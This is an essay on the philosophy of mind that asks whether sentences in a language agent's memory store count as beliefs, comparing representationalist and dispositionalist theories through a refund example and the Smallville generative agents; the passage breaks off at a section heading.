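# Representationalist and Dispositionalist Theories of Belief Applied to the Memory of Language Agents

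## How a language agent's memory works, and what the two theories of belief say

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has toward anything they take to be true, including trivial things such as that they have a head or that the coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have this attitude. Representationalists hold that a person believes something by having an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role in their thinking. Dispositionalists hold that a person believes something by being disposed to act, reason and react as someone who took it to be true would, whatever their internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised 2023) estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of the representationalist view.

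A language agent is a program that runs a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) in a loop of observing, storing, retrieving and acting. It keeps much of what it collects as ordinary sentences in files outside the model, so we can read these stored representations directly. We can't do that with humans, whom the dispute about belief has mostly concerned. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed that the best candidate for a language agent's believing something is its having a declarative sentence with that content in its memory. Some computer scientists also speak of belief here. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory from the ordinary state of a running program on the ground that we interpret the memory as the agent's beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. Whether *belief* is the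 right word depends partly on which theory of belief is right, and partly on what happens to a sentence between when the program writes it and when the agent acts.

### One cycle of a language agent

Suppose a shop uses a language agent for customer support. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4471 arrived with a cracked shade, the agent offers $40 back, and the customer accepts. The agent "observes" the customer's messages only in the sense that the program around the model receives them as text. The program then prompts the model to summarize the exchange, and the model outputs one line, "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40". The program writes that line to the memory store, the files or database outside the model where the agent keeps text between steps or sessions.

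Four days later the customer asks where the money is. By now the memory store may hold thousands of lines, too many to give the model at once, so the program selects a few, a step engineers call retrieval. The program copies these lines into the context, the text the model receives when it produces its next output, along with the shop's standing instructions and the new message. The model might then produce a command to pay $40 and a reply to the customer. The program carries out the command, and the result becomes the next observation.

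Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the step as a formula:

aₜ ~ π_θ(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

The program samples the action a at time t from a probability distribution that depends on the instructions I, the current observation o and the retrieved sentences m. In the formula, θ stands for the model's trained parameters and M for the whole store. M appears only inside the retrieval function, so a sentence in M that isn't retrieved into m has no direct effect on that action, though it may have shaped earlier actions whose results are still around. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du 2026) adds a second function that updates the store from the agent's latest input, action and feedback. The agent's conduct therefore determines what goes into the store, and one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

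The historical model is Smallville, a simulated town in which Park, Morris and colleagues ran twenty-five characters on the language model gpt-3.5-turbo (*Generative Agents*, 2023). Each character had a "memory stream", a list of sentences stored with the times they were created and last accessed. The first entries came from a one-paragraph biography that the program split at the semicolons, so a shopkeeper called John Lin started with entries about his wife, son and neighbours. Later entries recorded whatever happened near the character, including details such as "The refrigerator is empty".

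The program also stored conclusions. Whenever the summed importance of recent events passed a threshold, it showed the model the 100 latest entries, asked what questions they could answer, gathered entries relevant to those questions, and stored the model's inferences with pointers to the evidence. Park and colleagues call these inferences reflections. Asked to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with, the character Klaus picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew, when the model had only observations. When it also had reflections, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research. Storing inferences as well as a transcript makes it more tempting to say that the agents have beliefs, but Park and colleagues say they describe agents as doing things only for readability, without implying genuine agency. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents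 in Social Simulations* (2026) still uses agents that perceive, store, retrieve, reflect and plan in this way.

### Which sentences reach the model

Smallville's program chose memory entries by a three-part score, and according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of (game) hours since the program last retrieved the entry.
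- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it once, when the program creates the entry. Cleaning one's room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current query. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction.

The program rescales each of the three parts of an entry's score to run from 0 to 1 across all entries, by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. It then adds the parts with equal weight and copies the top-ranked entries into the context until it is full.

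Suppose the shop's agent uses this scheme, its memory store holds three sentences, and the context has room for two. The customer asks, "Where is the refund for order 4471?" The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Stored sentence | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agreed for order 4471: $40 | 100 | 0.606 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 0.82 → 1 | 2.00 |
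| The customer on order 4471 prefers email to phone | 10 | 0.951 → 0.90 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 1.76 |
| The warehouse is closed on Friday | 2 | 0.990 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.12 → 0 | 1.00 |

The program correctly leaves out the warehouse. Now suppose the customer writes only "How much longer will this take?" None of the three sentences closely resembles that question, and the similarities might be 0.40 for the refund, 0.45 for the email preference and 0.42 for the warehouse. Rescaled, these become 0, 1 and 0.40, and the totals become 1.00, 2.15 and 1.40. This time the program leaves out the refund, so the model has to answer a question about a refund without the only line that records it.

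The refund sentence had the same wording and importance rating for both questions, and the file was just as readable. It was outranked because rescaling stretched a 0.05 difference in similarity over the whole range, and because two other sentences happened to be more recent. Whether a stored sentence guides an action therefore depends on the other sentences in the store and on the customer's wording. Retrieving a sentence also resets its recency score, so a sentence that has been retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again, while the score of one that was passed over keeps falling. Park and colleagues list failure to retrieve the relevant memories among the most common errors of their agents.

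Du distinguishes fixed rules, like the score above, from designs in which the model itself requests a search or write, and from designs in which training has shaped when it does so. With Anthropic's memory tool, for instance, Claude checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task and requests file operations, which the developer's application then runs. In such a system, "the agent never looked it up" describes the model's outputs, whereas in Smallville it would describe the result of a formula to which the model contributes only importance ratings.

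### Kinds of memory store, and the weights

Stores also differ in what happens to a sentence after the program writes it. A growing log only gains entries; *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* classes the Smallville memory stream as one. If the shop later raises the refund on order 4471 to $60, a log holds both lines, and the old one can still be retrieved. A searchable store has an index for finding entries. Du notes that an index of embeddings can handle millions of records and find the most similar ones, but can't be used to find what caused what. A database with tables supports structured queries, but only if someone has designed the tables in advance. One system can be both a log and a searchable store, as in Smallville, where the program searches the log to read it.

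With a rewritten summary, the program has the model condense older text and keeps only the shorter version. In Du's example, an agent handles fifty interactions a day, and after a week the 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of compression. A rare instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive the first round but tends to vanish by the third. The summary of order 4471 might likewise shrink to "customer received a partial refund", and no stored sentence would then have the content that the refund is $40.

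Finally, a fact store overwrites old entries. In Mem0, a memory system for language agents, the model must compare each new fact with the existing ones and choose whether to add it, update an old entry, delete one, or change nothing. *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces the prompt. When the refund goes up to $60, the $40 entry disappears, so the store contains no contradiction to explain.

Commercial assistants have been moving toward memory that updates automatically. OpenAI's own evaluation compares ChatGPT's "saved memories" of 2024 with a 2026 system, Dreaming V3. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI as saying that the older entries often went stale and could contradict one another. The newer system edits its entries in the background. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* repeats OpenAI's example, in which "going to Singapore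 in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. It also reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that the summary users can inspect may not show everything ChatGPT remembers. So only some language agents have a memory that philosophers can read in full.

All four kinds of store lie outside the model's weights, the trained parameters that θ stood for in the formula. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of language models into three types: what training has encoded in the weights, what the context currently contains, and what an external store holds. Writing "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40" to a file does not change the weights. Conversely, the model can output that Paris is the capital of France, or that shops usually refund to the original card, when no file contains such a sentence. A retrieved sentence can affect an action only through activations, the numbers computed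 inside the model while it processes its context. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* allows that an agent's beliefs may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and model parameters. This position is looser than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, and it leaves open which of these places one would have to inspect to find out what an agent believes.

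### The two theories of belief

Eric Schwitzgebel briefly defines both theories in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), using the belief that there is beer in the fridge as his example for each. According to representationalism, a person who believes this has a representation with the content *there is beer in the fridge* stored in their mind and available for relevant reasoning. When they want a cold beer, they retrieve it, do a little practical reasoning and walk to the kitchen. When somebody asks whether there is any beer, they retrieve the same representation and say yes. On the standard formulation, the representation must also be in use, or fit for use, in the ways characteristic of belief. Philosophers describe such a representation as being in the person's "belief box", a metaphor for a causal role that need not correspond to any place in the head. Jerry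 Fodor, a prominent advocate of the view, took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought".

According to dispositionalism, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go to the fridge when one wants a beer, to say yes when asked whether there is any, to conclude that there is beer in the house, to be surprised if the fridge is empty, and so on. The list is open-ended and covers action, inference and, on some versions, conscious feeling. A representation may underlie these dispositions, but dispositionalists do not define belief in terms of it. Schwitzgebel, who holds this view, compares belief to a personality trait. An extravert is someone who mostly acts and reacts as extraverts do, and they need not have a particular internal state that encodes the trait.

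According to Schwitzgebel, representationalists commit themselves to a kind of inner architecture and leave it fairly open how far the stored contents guide behaviour, while dispositionalists commit themselves to the guidance of behaviour and leave the architecture open. In the shop example, a representationalist would examine the memory store, the retrieval step and what the model does with a retrieved line. A dispositionalist would test the agent in many situations, phrasing the question differently each time, to see whether it consistently acts as if the refund is $40.

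One more piece of philosophers' vocabulary fits the agent cycle closely. A belief is *occurrent* while it is at the front of someone's mind and *standing* the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains how the common storage picture accommodates this: the person has the standing belief as long as the representation is in memory, and the occurrent one while they have retrieved it for active use. On that picture, the line about order 4471 would be a standing belief in M and an occurrent one in m. (Many philosophers say "dispositional" where this text says "standing". The usage does not commit them to dispositionalism.)

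### Belief, knowledge and held information

Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, which Edmund Gettier criticised in 1963, knowledge is belief that is true and justified, and most later accounts still hold that whoever knows something also believes it. Suppose the model condensed the lamp conversation badly and the customer had accepted $45. If the stored line is one of the agent's beliefs, that belief is false, and the agent does not know what the refund is. The error counts against knowledge but not against belief, since people often have false beliefs.

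A system can also hold information without believing it, as a filing cabinet holds contracts. If the program logs whole conversations, it will eventually log a customer's message that reads "You promised me $400". The content *the shop promised this customer $400* is then in the memory store, in plain English, and retrieval may well find it. Most people would hesitate to say that the agent believes it, because the log records only that the customer made a claim. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* calls for agents that weigh where an entry came from, treating a first-hand observation differently from the report of an untrusted agent. In representationalist terms, the customer's claim is in the agent's memory but not in its belief box.

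Some representationalists set a lower threshold for belief. Eric Mandelbaum holds that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the mind has stored the representation and it has begun to influence their thinking. By that standard, a logged claim of $400 might count as a belief if it slightly raises the model's next offer. Cases like this make it hard to use storage as the test of belief without explaining in detail what the stored item does.

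Acting on a claim does not prove belief in it either. Philosophers distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is more voluntary and more tied to a particular context. A scientist, for example, may adopt a theory as the basis for research while doubting that it is literally true. A shop might instruct its agent to pay whatever amount the agent's memory lists, without question. Payments made on that instruction would be weaker evidence of belief than payments accompanied by matching answers and inferences.

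Engineers often use "belief" in a technical sense. In the mathematics of decision under partial information, a belief state is an internal summary of the past that stands in for the true state of the world, and Du describes an agent's memory as playing that role. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes belief from memory. It compares two versions of an agent in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. One tracked only what the agent had already seen, and the other also represented where unseen objects might be. The second did consistently better. "Belief" in that experiment means an estimate under uncertainty, close to what philosophers call a degree of belief or credence. In the philosophical sense, a belief need not involve uncertainty, so an unqualified line about a refund is as good a candidate for a belief as any estimate.

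### The refund and its variants

The line "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40" is a simple case for testing both theories, and four variants of the case test them in different ways.

- **It pays $40.** The customer asks about the money, the program retrieves the line, and the model outputs a command to pay $40 and a reply that gives the same figure. The sentence is in the store, it does its work, and the agent's conduct matches it.
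- **It never looks the sentence up.** The line stays in the store, intact and readable. Retrieval passes it over, as it did when the customer asked only how much longer things would take, and the agent replies that it can find no refund on the order.
- **It pays $60.** The line about $40 is in the store, and the agent orders a payment of $60 all the same.
- **It follows a rule it never wrote down.** The agent regularly asks for a photograph before it agrees to any refund for damage, and no sentence in its store mentions photographs. Du describes a support agent of the opposite kind, which distils hundreds of returns into a written rule that customers with items damaged within seven days can have an express replacement. There one can point to the sentence. With the photographs there is only the habit, and whatever in the weights or the shop's instructions produces it.

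## The case that a stored sentence is a belief

Representationalists wrote about sentences stored in the head decades before anyone built a language agent. In Jerry Fodor's version, these sentences belong to an unspoken language of thought that all humans share. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with an imaginary robot whose memory contains a sentence in machine code that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When asked what water is made of, the robot finds that sentence, combines it with others according to rules, and gives the right answer. Fodor thought that human minds work in roughly this way.

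Part of Fodor's evidence was that thoughts seem to have parts that we can rearrange. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi, another ancient Chinese philosopher, can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We can also think things that have never occurred to us, such as that elephants despise bowling. Sentences allow this because we can reuse words in new combinations, so Fodor concluded that thoughts also consist of something like words. Other philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and Peter Carruthers, have tied the structure of thought more closely to the language the thinker speaks. Their version fits a language agent better, because the agent's stored sentences are in English or another human language.

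### Fodor's conditions and the memory file

In 1987 Fodor proposed a test for whether a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote it in *AI Wellbeing*. The theory has to posit states that meet three conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalizations implicit in commonsense psychology are largely true of them. One such generalization is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

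None of Fodor's conditions mentions neurons or consciousness, so his test does not exclude machines from the start. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the representationalist definition of belief and apply the conditions to the characters in Smallville. The characters' memories are text files of English sentences about what they have observed and what they want, and English sentences are plainly true or false. Having a given sentence in memory plays a direct causal role in what the character does. We can also reason about a character's behaviour from its beliefs, as we do with people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to resist the conclusion that the characters have beliefs in Fodor's sense, and that "their language of thought is English".

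The argument is valid, but each premise gets only a sentence or so of support. The best evidence for the commonsense premise is an episode that they discuss in connection with other theories of belief. One character, Isabella, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other characters, gathered materials and got help with decorating the café, and it is hard to explain what unified all this activity without mentioning the party. The guests fit the pattern less well. According to Park and colleagues, twelve characters had heard about the party and five turned up. Three of the absentees cited other commitments (a painter said he was busy with a coming show), which is an ordinary explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. The other four told the interviewers that they would like to go, but had made no plan to do so on the day. Fodor required only that the generalizations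 be *largely* true, and people miss parties too. Still, if four of twelve guests wanted to attend and made no plan to, the premise needs that qualification.

### Cutting off access to the memory stream

The evidence for the causal premise is better, because Park and colleagues tested it with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They let the characters live through two simulated days with full memory, then asked them five questions in each of five categories. "Who is running for mayor?" tested memory, and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" tested reactions. The model answered under four conditions, which differed in how much of the character's memory stream it could read. For comparison, crowdworkers watched a replay of a character's life, read its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice. A hundred evaluators then ranked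 the answers by believability, and a rating system like the one used for chess players turned the rankings into scores.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Model with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Model with observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Model with observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Model with nothing from the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference between two rows was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the model without memory. Park and colleagues describe the gap between the best and worst versions of the agent as eight standard deviations, but those standard deviations measure the rating system's uncertainty about each score, not how much the evaluators disagreed. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

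The design is especially useful here because all the versions shared the same history, and the experimenters changed only what the model could read during the interview. When Abigail, an animator, lost access to her observations, she denied knowing an acquaintance called Rajiv. With access, she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. The entries about Rajiv were in the file both times, so the difference came from whether the program used them.

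The experiment supports the fairly coarse claim that the memory stream as a whole affects what the characters say. Park and colleagues switched off whole categories of entries, and the evaluators judged whether answers were believable, not whether a particular line had caused them. A separate check came closer to testing single sentences. When characters said that they knew about Isabella's party or a candidate for mayor, the researchers searched the memory stream for the conversation in which they had heard of it, and found one every time. But stored information didn't always show up in the characters' answers. Rajiv had heard about the candidate and still told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Researchers have also edited the memories of more recent agents and sometimes seen no change in behavior, so the Smallville result doesn't show that every stored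 line affects what an agent does.

### The same words as a belief and as a wish

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not committed to the view that merely storing a sentence is enough for belief. On that view, Abigail would have gone on believing things about Rajiv while the program kept those sentences from the model. *AI Wellbeing* calls having a sentence in the memory stream the best candidate for believing it, but adds that this state brings the right dispositions with it, given how the rest of the system works. The later *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2024) says more explicitly that stored sentences count as an agent's beliefs or desires because of the roles the architecture assigns to them. It notes that in a human mind, a representation with the content *I am eating* could be a belief or a desire, depending on how it is used in planning action.

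Fodor's talk of a "belief box" was meant to capture the idea that one representation can figure in several attitudes. A person can believe that tigers are orange, doubt it or hope for it, and the representation is the same each time, but the person's relation to it differs. The boxes stand for those relations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, trace the metaphor to Stephen Schiffer in 1981 and complain that it makes people think of a container. They say that if the boxes are read as relations, the metaphor implies nothing about storage, and a mind could have one store or many.

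Suppose the shop's agent has stored the sentence "The customer on order 4471 is satisfied". If the sentence is a belief, the agent should close the case, but if it is a desire, the agent should offer the customer something more. The words are the same, so the difference must come from how the system uses them.

Smallville's program, by contrast, keeps observations, reflections, plans and desires in a single list and scores them all by the same formula. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a desire that P is an entry that reads *You desire that P*. But this is a different sentence from P, and on Fodor's account somebody with that sentence in the belief box has a belief about their own desires. The program stores a description of a desire in its only box, rather than P in a desire box, and relies on the language model to read the description and act as if it had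 the desire. So the role an entry plays in Smallville depends largely on how the model responds to its wording.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also sketch an agent with separate modules for perceptions, beliefs, and desires and plans. They want it to satisfy global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when a central workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the mind. Each module would process its contents differently, so the belief module would draw inferences from its sentences and the desire module would generate further desires. This is much closer to having boxes. However, the selected sentences would arrive together in one workspace, and the model would presumably need labels to identify which module each came from. It seems hard to build a language agent whose architecture fixes a sentence's role independently of how the model reads it.

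### What a belief has that a quotation lacks

Besides desires and logged claims like the customer's claim of $400, an agent's memory can hold other kinds of sentence that most people would hesitate to call beliefs. The shop's agent might have the following four lines in one file, and a program that compares only embeddings might retrieve all of them for a question about the refund.

| Stored line | What would make it faulty | If the shop raises the refund to $60 |
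|---|---|---|
| Refund agreed for order 4471: $40 | The agreed amount is not $40 | The line needs correcting |
| Suppose we had refused a refund on order 4471 | Being false is no fault | It can stay |
| Customer wrote: "You promised me $400" | The customer wrote something else | It can stay |
| Always refund to the original card | It isn't the shop's policy | It can stay |

The distinction in the middle column comes from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, illustrate it with somebody who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it's false, but somebody who believes it has a defective belief, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen.

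Hofweber and colleagues use this idea to argue that some language models have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. If an internal state represents the world wrongly but helps to predict the text, it has done what it was supposed to do. Its standard of correctness is therefore success at prediction and not truth, so it isn't a belief. They think further training can change this. If people rate the model's answers and reward truthful ones, its internal states may acquire truth as part of their purpose. Hofweber and colleagues admit the difficulty that raters can only reward what they themselves think is true.

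Their argument concerns states inside the model, but a line in a memory store is different. The shop keeps the file so that the agent will have the right amounts, so a wrong amount in the refund line is an error whatever standard applies to the model's inner states, and a fact store such as Mem0 treats it as one.

But a printed price list is also meant to be accurate, and it has no beliefs. So being meant to be accurate can't be enough to make something a belief. Unlike the price list, the agent can combine the refund line with others and act on the result. A stored sentence seems to be a belief only if it is a mistake when false and the system reasons and acts from it as true.

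A stored line's label and its role can differ in a badly designed agent. Suppose the model reads the customer's complaint about $400 and promptly pays $400. The line is labeled as a quotation, but the agent has used it as a premise. A representationalist who takes the role seriously should say that the agent came to believe the customer, or at least to treat the claim as a belief, and that the label made no difference.

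### Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory

"Reasons and acts from it as true" is still vague. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to specify the role using psychologists' findings about belief. Their view is a form of psychofunctionalism, on which mental states are defined by their causal roles and scientists have to discover what those roles are. (David Lewis defended the older alternative, on which common sense already contains the definitions.) Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that the generalizations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relations these are.

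They also argue that dispositionalists can't explain how beliefs cause anything. A glass may be fragile for years and break only when something hits it. In the same way, a disposition to behave as if P produces no behaviour until some mental event triggers it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation. If dispositionalists accept this, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say, then representations play the causal role that beliefs were supposed to play. The shop's agent fits this description well. It may be disposed for four days to pay $40, and it finally pays because the program copies a line into the context.

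Several of the findings they discuss concern the form of a representation rather than its subject matter:

- People sort playing cards faster, and with fewer mistakes, when the instruction is to pick out spades and clubs than when it is to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two instructions cover exactly the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that people who got the negative instruction have a belief with a "not" in it, which takes extra processing.
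- A person can believe something about a thing under one name and not under another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by two representations of the same thing that the person hasn't connected.
- After reading "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", people respond faster to "8" if the experimenters flash a "3" too briefly for them to notice. Flashing "8" does not speed up "3". This suggests that the mind carries out the inference automatically, on the basis of the sentence's form.

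A language agent can easily reproduce the puzzle about names. Suppose the refund line mentions only order 4471, and the customer writes as "Ms Rao" without giving the number. The agent may tell her that she has no refund coming and still pay it correctly when somebody asks about order 4471. The contents of the file explain both responses.

Other findings concern how beliefs change. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and a colleague had people spend time on the dull task of turning knobs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than the people paid $20 did. The standard explanation is that $20 justified the lie and $1 did not, so the people paid $1 felt an uncomfortable conflict between having lied for almost nothing and being good people. They resolved it by coming to believe that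 the task had been fun, which meant they hadn't lied. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance.

People also rate an item more highly after choosing it and lower after rejecting it. The effect is larger in patients with amnesia who can't form explicit new memories, which suggests that it doesn't require conscious reasoning about the choice. In the "sleeper effect", someone may dismiss a claim because it comes from an unreliable newspaper, yet the belief may grow stronger over time as its link to the source weakens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask why a disposition should grow stronger when nobody has exercised it.

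These are all facts about what people are disposed to do, so a dispositionalist can accept them. The dispute is over what follows from explaining them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that if representations explain the central facts about belief, then beliefs are relations to representations, and that one can't accept the explanation while treating representations as incidental to belief.

### Schwitzgebel's reply

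Schwitzgebel complained in 2013 that psychofunctionalists offered only promises or a cartoon sketch of the mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum present their list of generalizations as the answer, but it did not persuade him. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he still accuses representationalists of overcommitting on the architecture of the mind and "reifying a cartoon sketch". He also thinks that dispositionalists focus on what we care about, and should care about, when we say that somebody believes something.

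Schwitzgebel raised the worry about architecture before Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's paper appeared. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he wrote that cognitive science was too unsettled to justify a commitment to representations of any particular kind. He said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could one day identify the structure you have when you believe your daughter is at school.

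Anybody can open a language agent's memory file and point to the line about the refund, but that is only half of what Schwitzgebel asked for. He wanted the structure that a person has if they believe the thing in question, so we would also have to find that the line and the believer's pattern of conduct go together. Rajiv's memory and conduct, for example, did not match, since he had the relevant memory but answered like somebody who had barely heard of the election. Schwitzgebel's uncertainty about architecture loses some of its force for the memory store, which engineers designed and understand, but not for the language model, because nobody designed the arrangement of its weights in the same way.

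His definition of belief can also accommodate the psychological findings. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he allows scientists as well as ordinary people to construct the dispositional profile that defines a believer of P. That profile could then include the tendency, found in dissonance research, to feel uncomfortable on hearing evidence against P.

Representationalists and dispositionalists are each right about a different question. If the shop's manager wants to know why the agent told the customer that there was no refund, the low ranking of the refund line explains it, while a list of the agent's dispositions doesn't. If the manager is deciding whether to let the agent handle refunds, the manager needs to know how it will act with the customers it is likely to meet, and the file is only evidence about that. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument shows that we need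 representations to explain conduct. To conclude that the stored line is the belief, we also need the premise that a belief *is* whatever best explains the conduct, which Schwitzgebel rejects.

### Why a psychofunctionalist might deny that agents have beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give representationalism its most detailed recent defence, but their theory is harder for language agents to satisfy than Fodor's three conditions. If the role of belief is whatever role psychologists find in humans, a stored sentence has to behave like a human belief to count as one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a psychofunctionalist may not grant agents beliefs, because agents differ so much from us internally. The entries in Smallville's memory stream can be compared with some of the generalizations on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list.

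| Human beliefs, according to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Entries in the Smallville memory stream |
|---|---|
| People acquire them automatically | The program records whatever happens near the character |
| They become more accessible each time a person activates them | Retrieval resets an entry's recency score, so the program is more likely to pick it again |
| They grow stronger if a person leaves them alone | An entry's recency score falls with every hour that the program doesn't retrieve it |
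| Contrary evidence causes discomfort, which people try to relieve | The program adds the new entry and keeps the old one, and nothing corresponds to discomfort |

Two rows match and two don't. Nobody has said how many have to match, so a psychofunctionalist could either accept or deny that the entries are beliefs. A programmer could also improve the match in an afternoon by making unused entries gain points instead of losing them, but it would be odd if this turned the entries into beliefs.

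A standard objection to psychofunctionalism is that it is chauvinistic, because it makes human quirks a condition for having a mind. If we met intelligent aliens who remembered, planned and argued as we do but never felt dissonance, most of us would still say that they had beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer a commonsense account of the role of belief, such as Lewis's. Engineers design agents to work roughly as common sense says people do, so the stored sentences fit that account almost automatically. Under this account agents have beliefs, but its defenders can no longer cite the experimental findings as an argument, because those findings support a theory on which agents may have no beliefs.

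### Does the sentence mean anything to the agent?

Fodor's first condition raises a different problem. "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40" is true or false only because English speakers use those words in certain ways. The same goes for a note on a refrigerator. Philosophers say that the note has *derived* meaning, which it gets from the people who write and read it, while thoughts have *original* meaning, which they don't get from any reader. Fodor's inner sentences can't get their meaning from readers, because nobody reads them. If the sentences in the agent's file mean something only to us, they are our representations and not the agent's.

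One reply is that the line would work without human readers. Suppose the shop replaced its English sentences with a code that the model could interpret and no employee could. The agent would still pay $40 on order 4471, and it would still be a mistake for the file to contain the code for $50. On Fred Dretske's theory of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes, a system represents P if it has a part whose function is to be in a certain state only when P is the case. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards deeper water with less oxygen, and the magnets represent that direction although no bacterium reads them. The refund line has a similar function, and it guides what the agent does.

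This answers only part of the objection. The bacteria's magnets got their function from evolution, whereas the refund line got its function from the shop's developers, so a sceptic can say that the agent has borrowed the function instead of the meaning. Dretske also thought that a believer needs many systems with functions, which work together, guide behaviour and come partly from learning. The file has learned nothing, but the language model has learned through training to respond to "refund" and "$40" in ways that suit refunds and dollars.

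Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a test that bears on the same worry. A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but we don't credit it with beliefs, and they suggest that this is because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The shop's agent passes the test because it can pay $40 on order 4471 without any developer or manager having thought about that payment. It would fail if an employee were secretly typing each reply. The test shows that the agent's conduct isn't somebody else's, though it doesn't show that the agent understands its sentences.

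Whether language models understand words is a much larger dispute, and Hofweber and colleagues grant that the models' internal states represent something. Some philosophers and computer scientists would look for the agent's beliefs in the model's activations and treat the file as a set of notes. But even a representationalist who locates the beliefs in the file must appeal to the model to answer the objection about borrowed meaning. The stored words guide the agent as English sentences only because the model has learned to use English. If the model were removed, or replaced with one trained only on another language, the file would contain the same line, but there would be no reason to say that anything believed it.

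## The case that belief belongs to the whole system

Dispositionalists have a simple explanation of why the refund line does nothing without a suitable model. They would say that the belief belonged to the model, the program, the memory store and the shop's instructions together, rather than to the line, because only together were they disposed to pay $40, to give that figure when asked, and to reason from it. An agent that had these dispositions for some other reason would have the same belief.

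### Belief defined by action

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate narrow dispositionalism, the version that leaves out conscious experience, by quoting two definitions that make no reference to a brain, a memory or a sentence. Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1984 that someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. On his account, they desire that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1990 that someone believes that a state of affairs obtains exactly when, given their desires, needs and surroundings, they are disposed to act as if it did.

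Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire and desire partly in terms of belief, so a single action can't reveal either. Suppose the agent pays $40 on order 4471. It may believe that the shop agreed to $40 and want to pay the agreed amount, or it may believe that the shop agreed to $60 and want to save the shop $20. To tell which, we need to know what the agent would do in other situations. If the manager asked whether the shop still owed anything, an agent that believed the shop had agreed to $60, and had no reason to lie to the manager, would say $20.

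Definitions like these are easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, as long as it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. So a language agent may have beliefs in this sense but have little in common with a human believer.

### What a believer would do, conclude and feel

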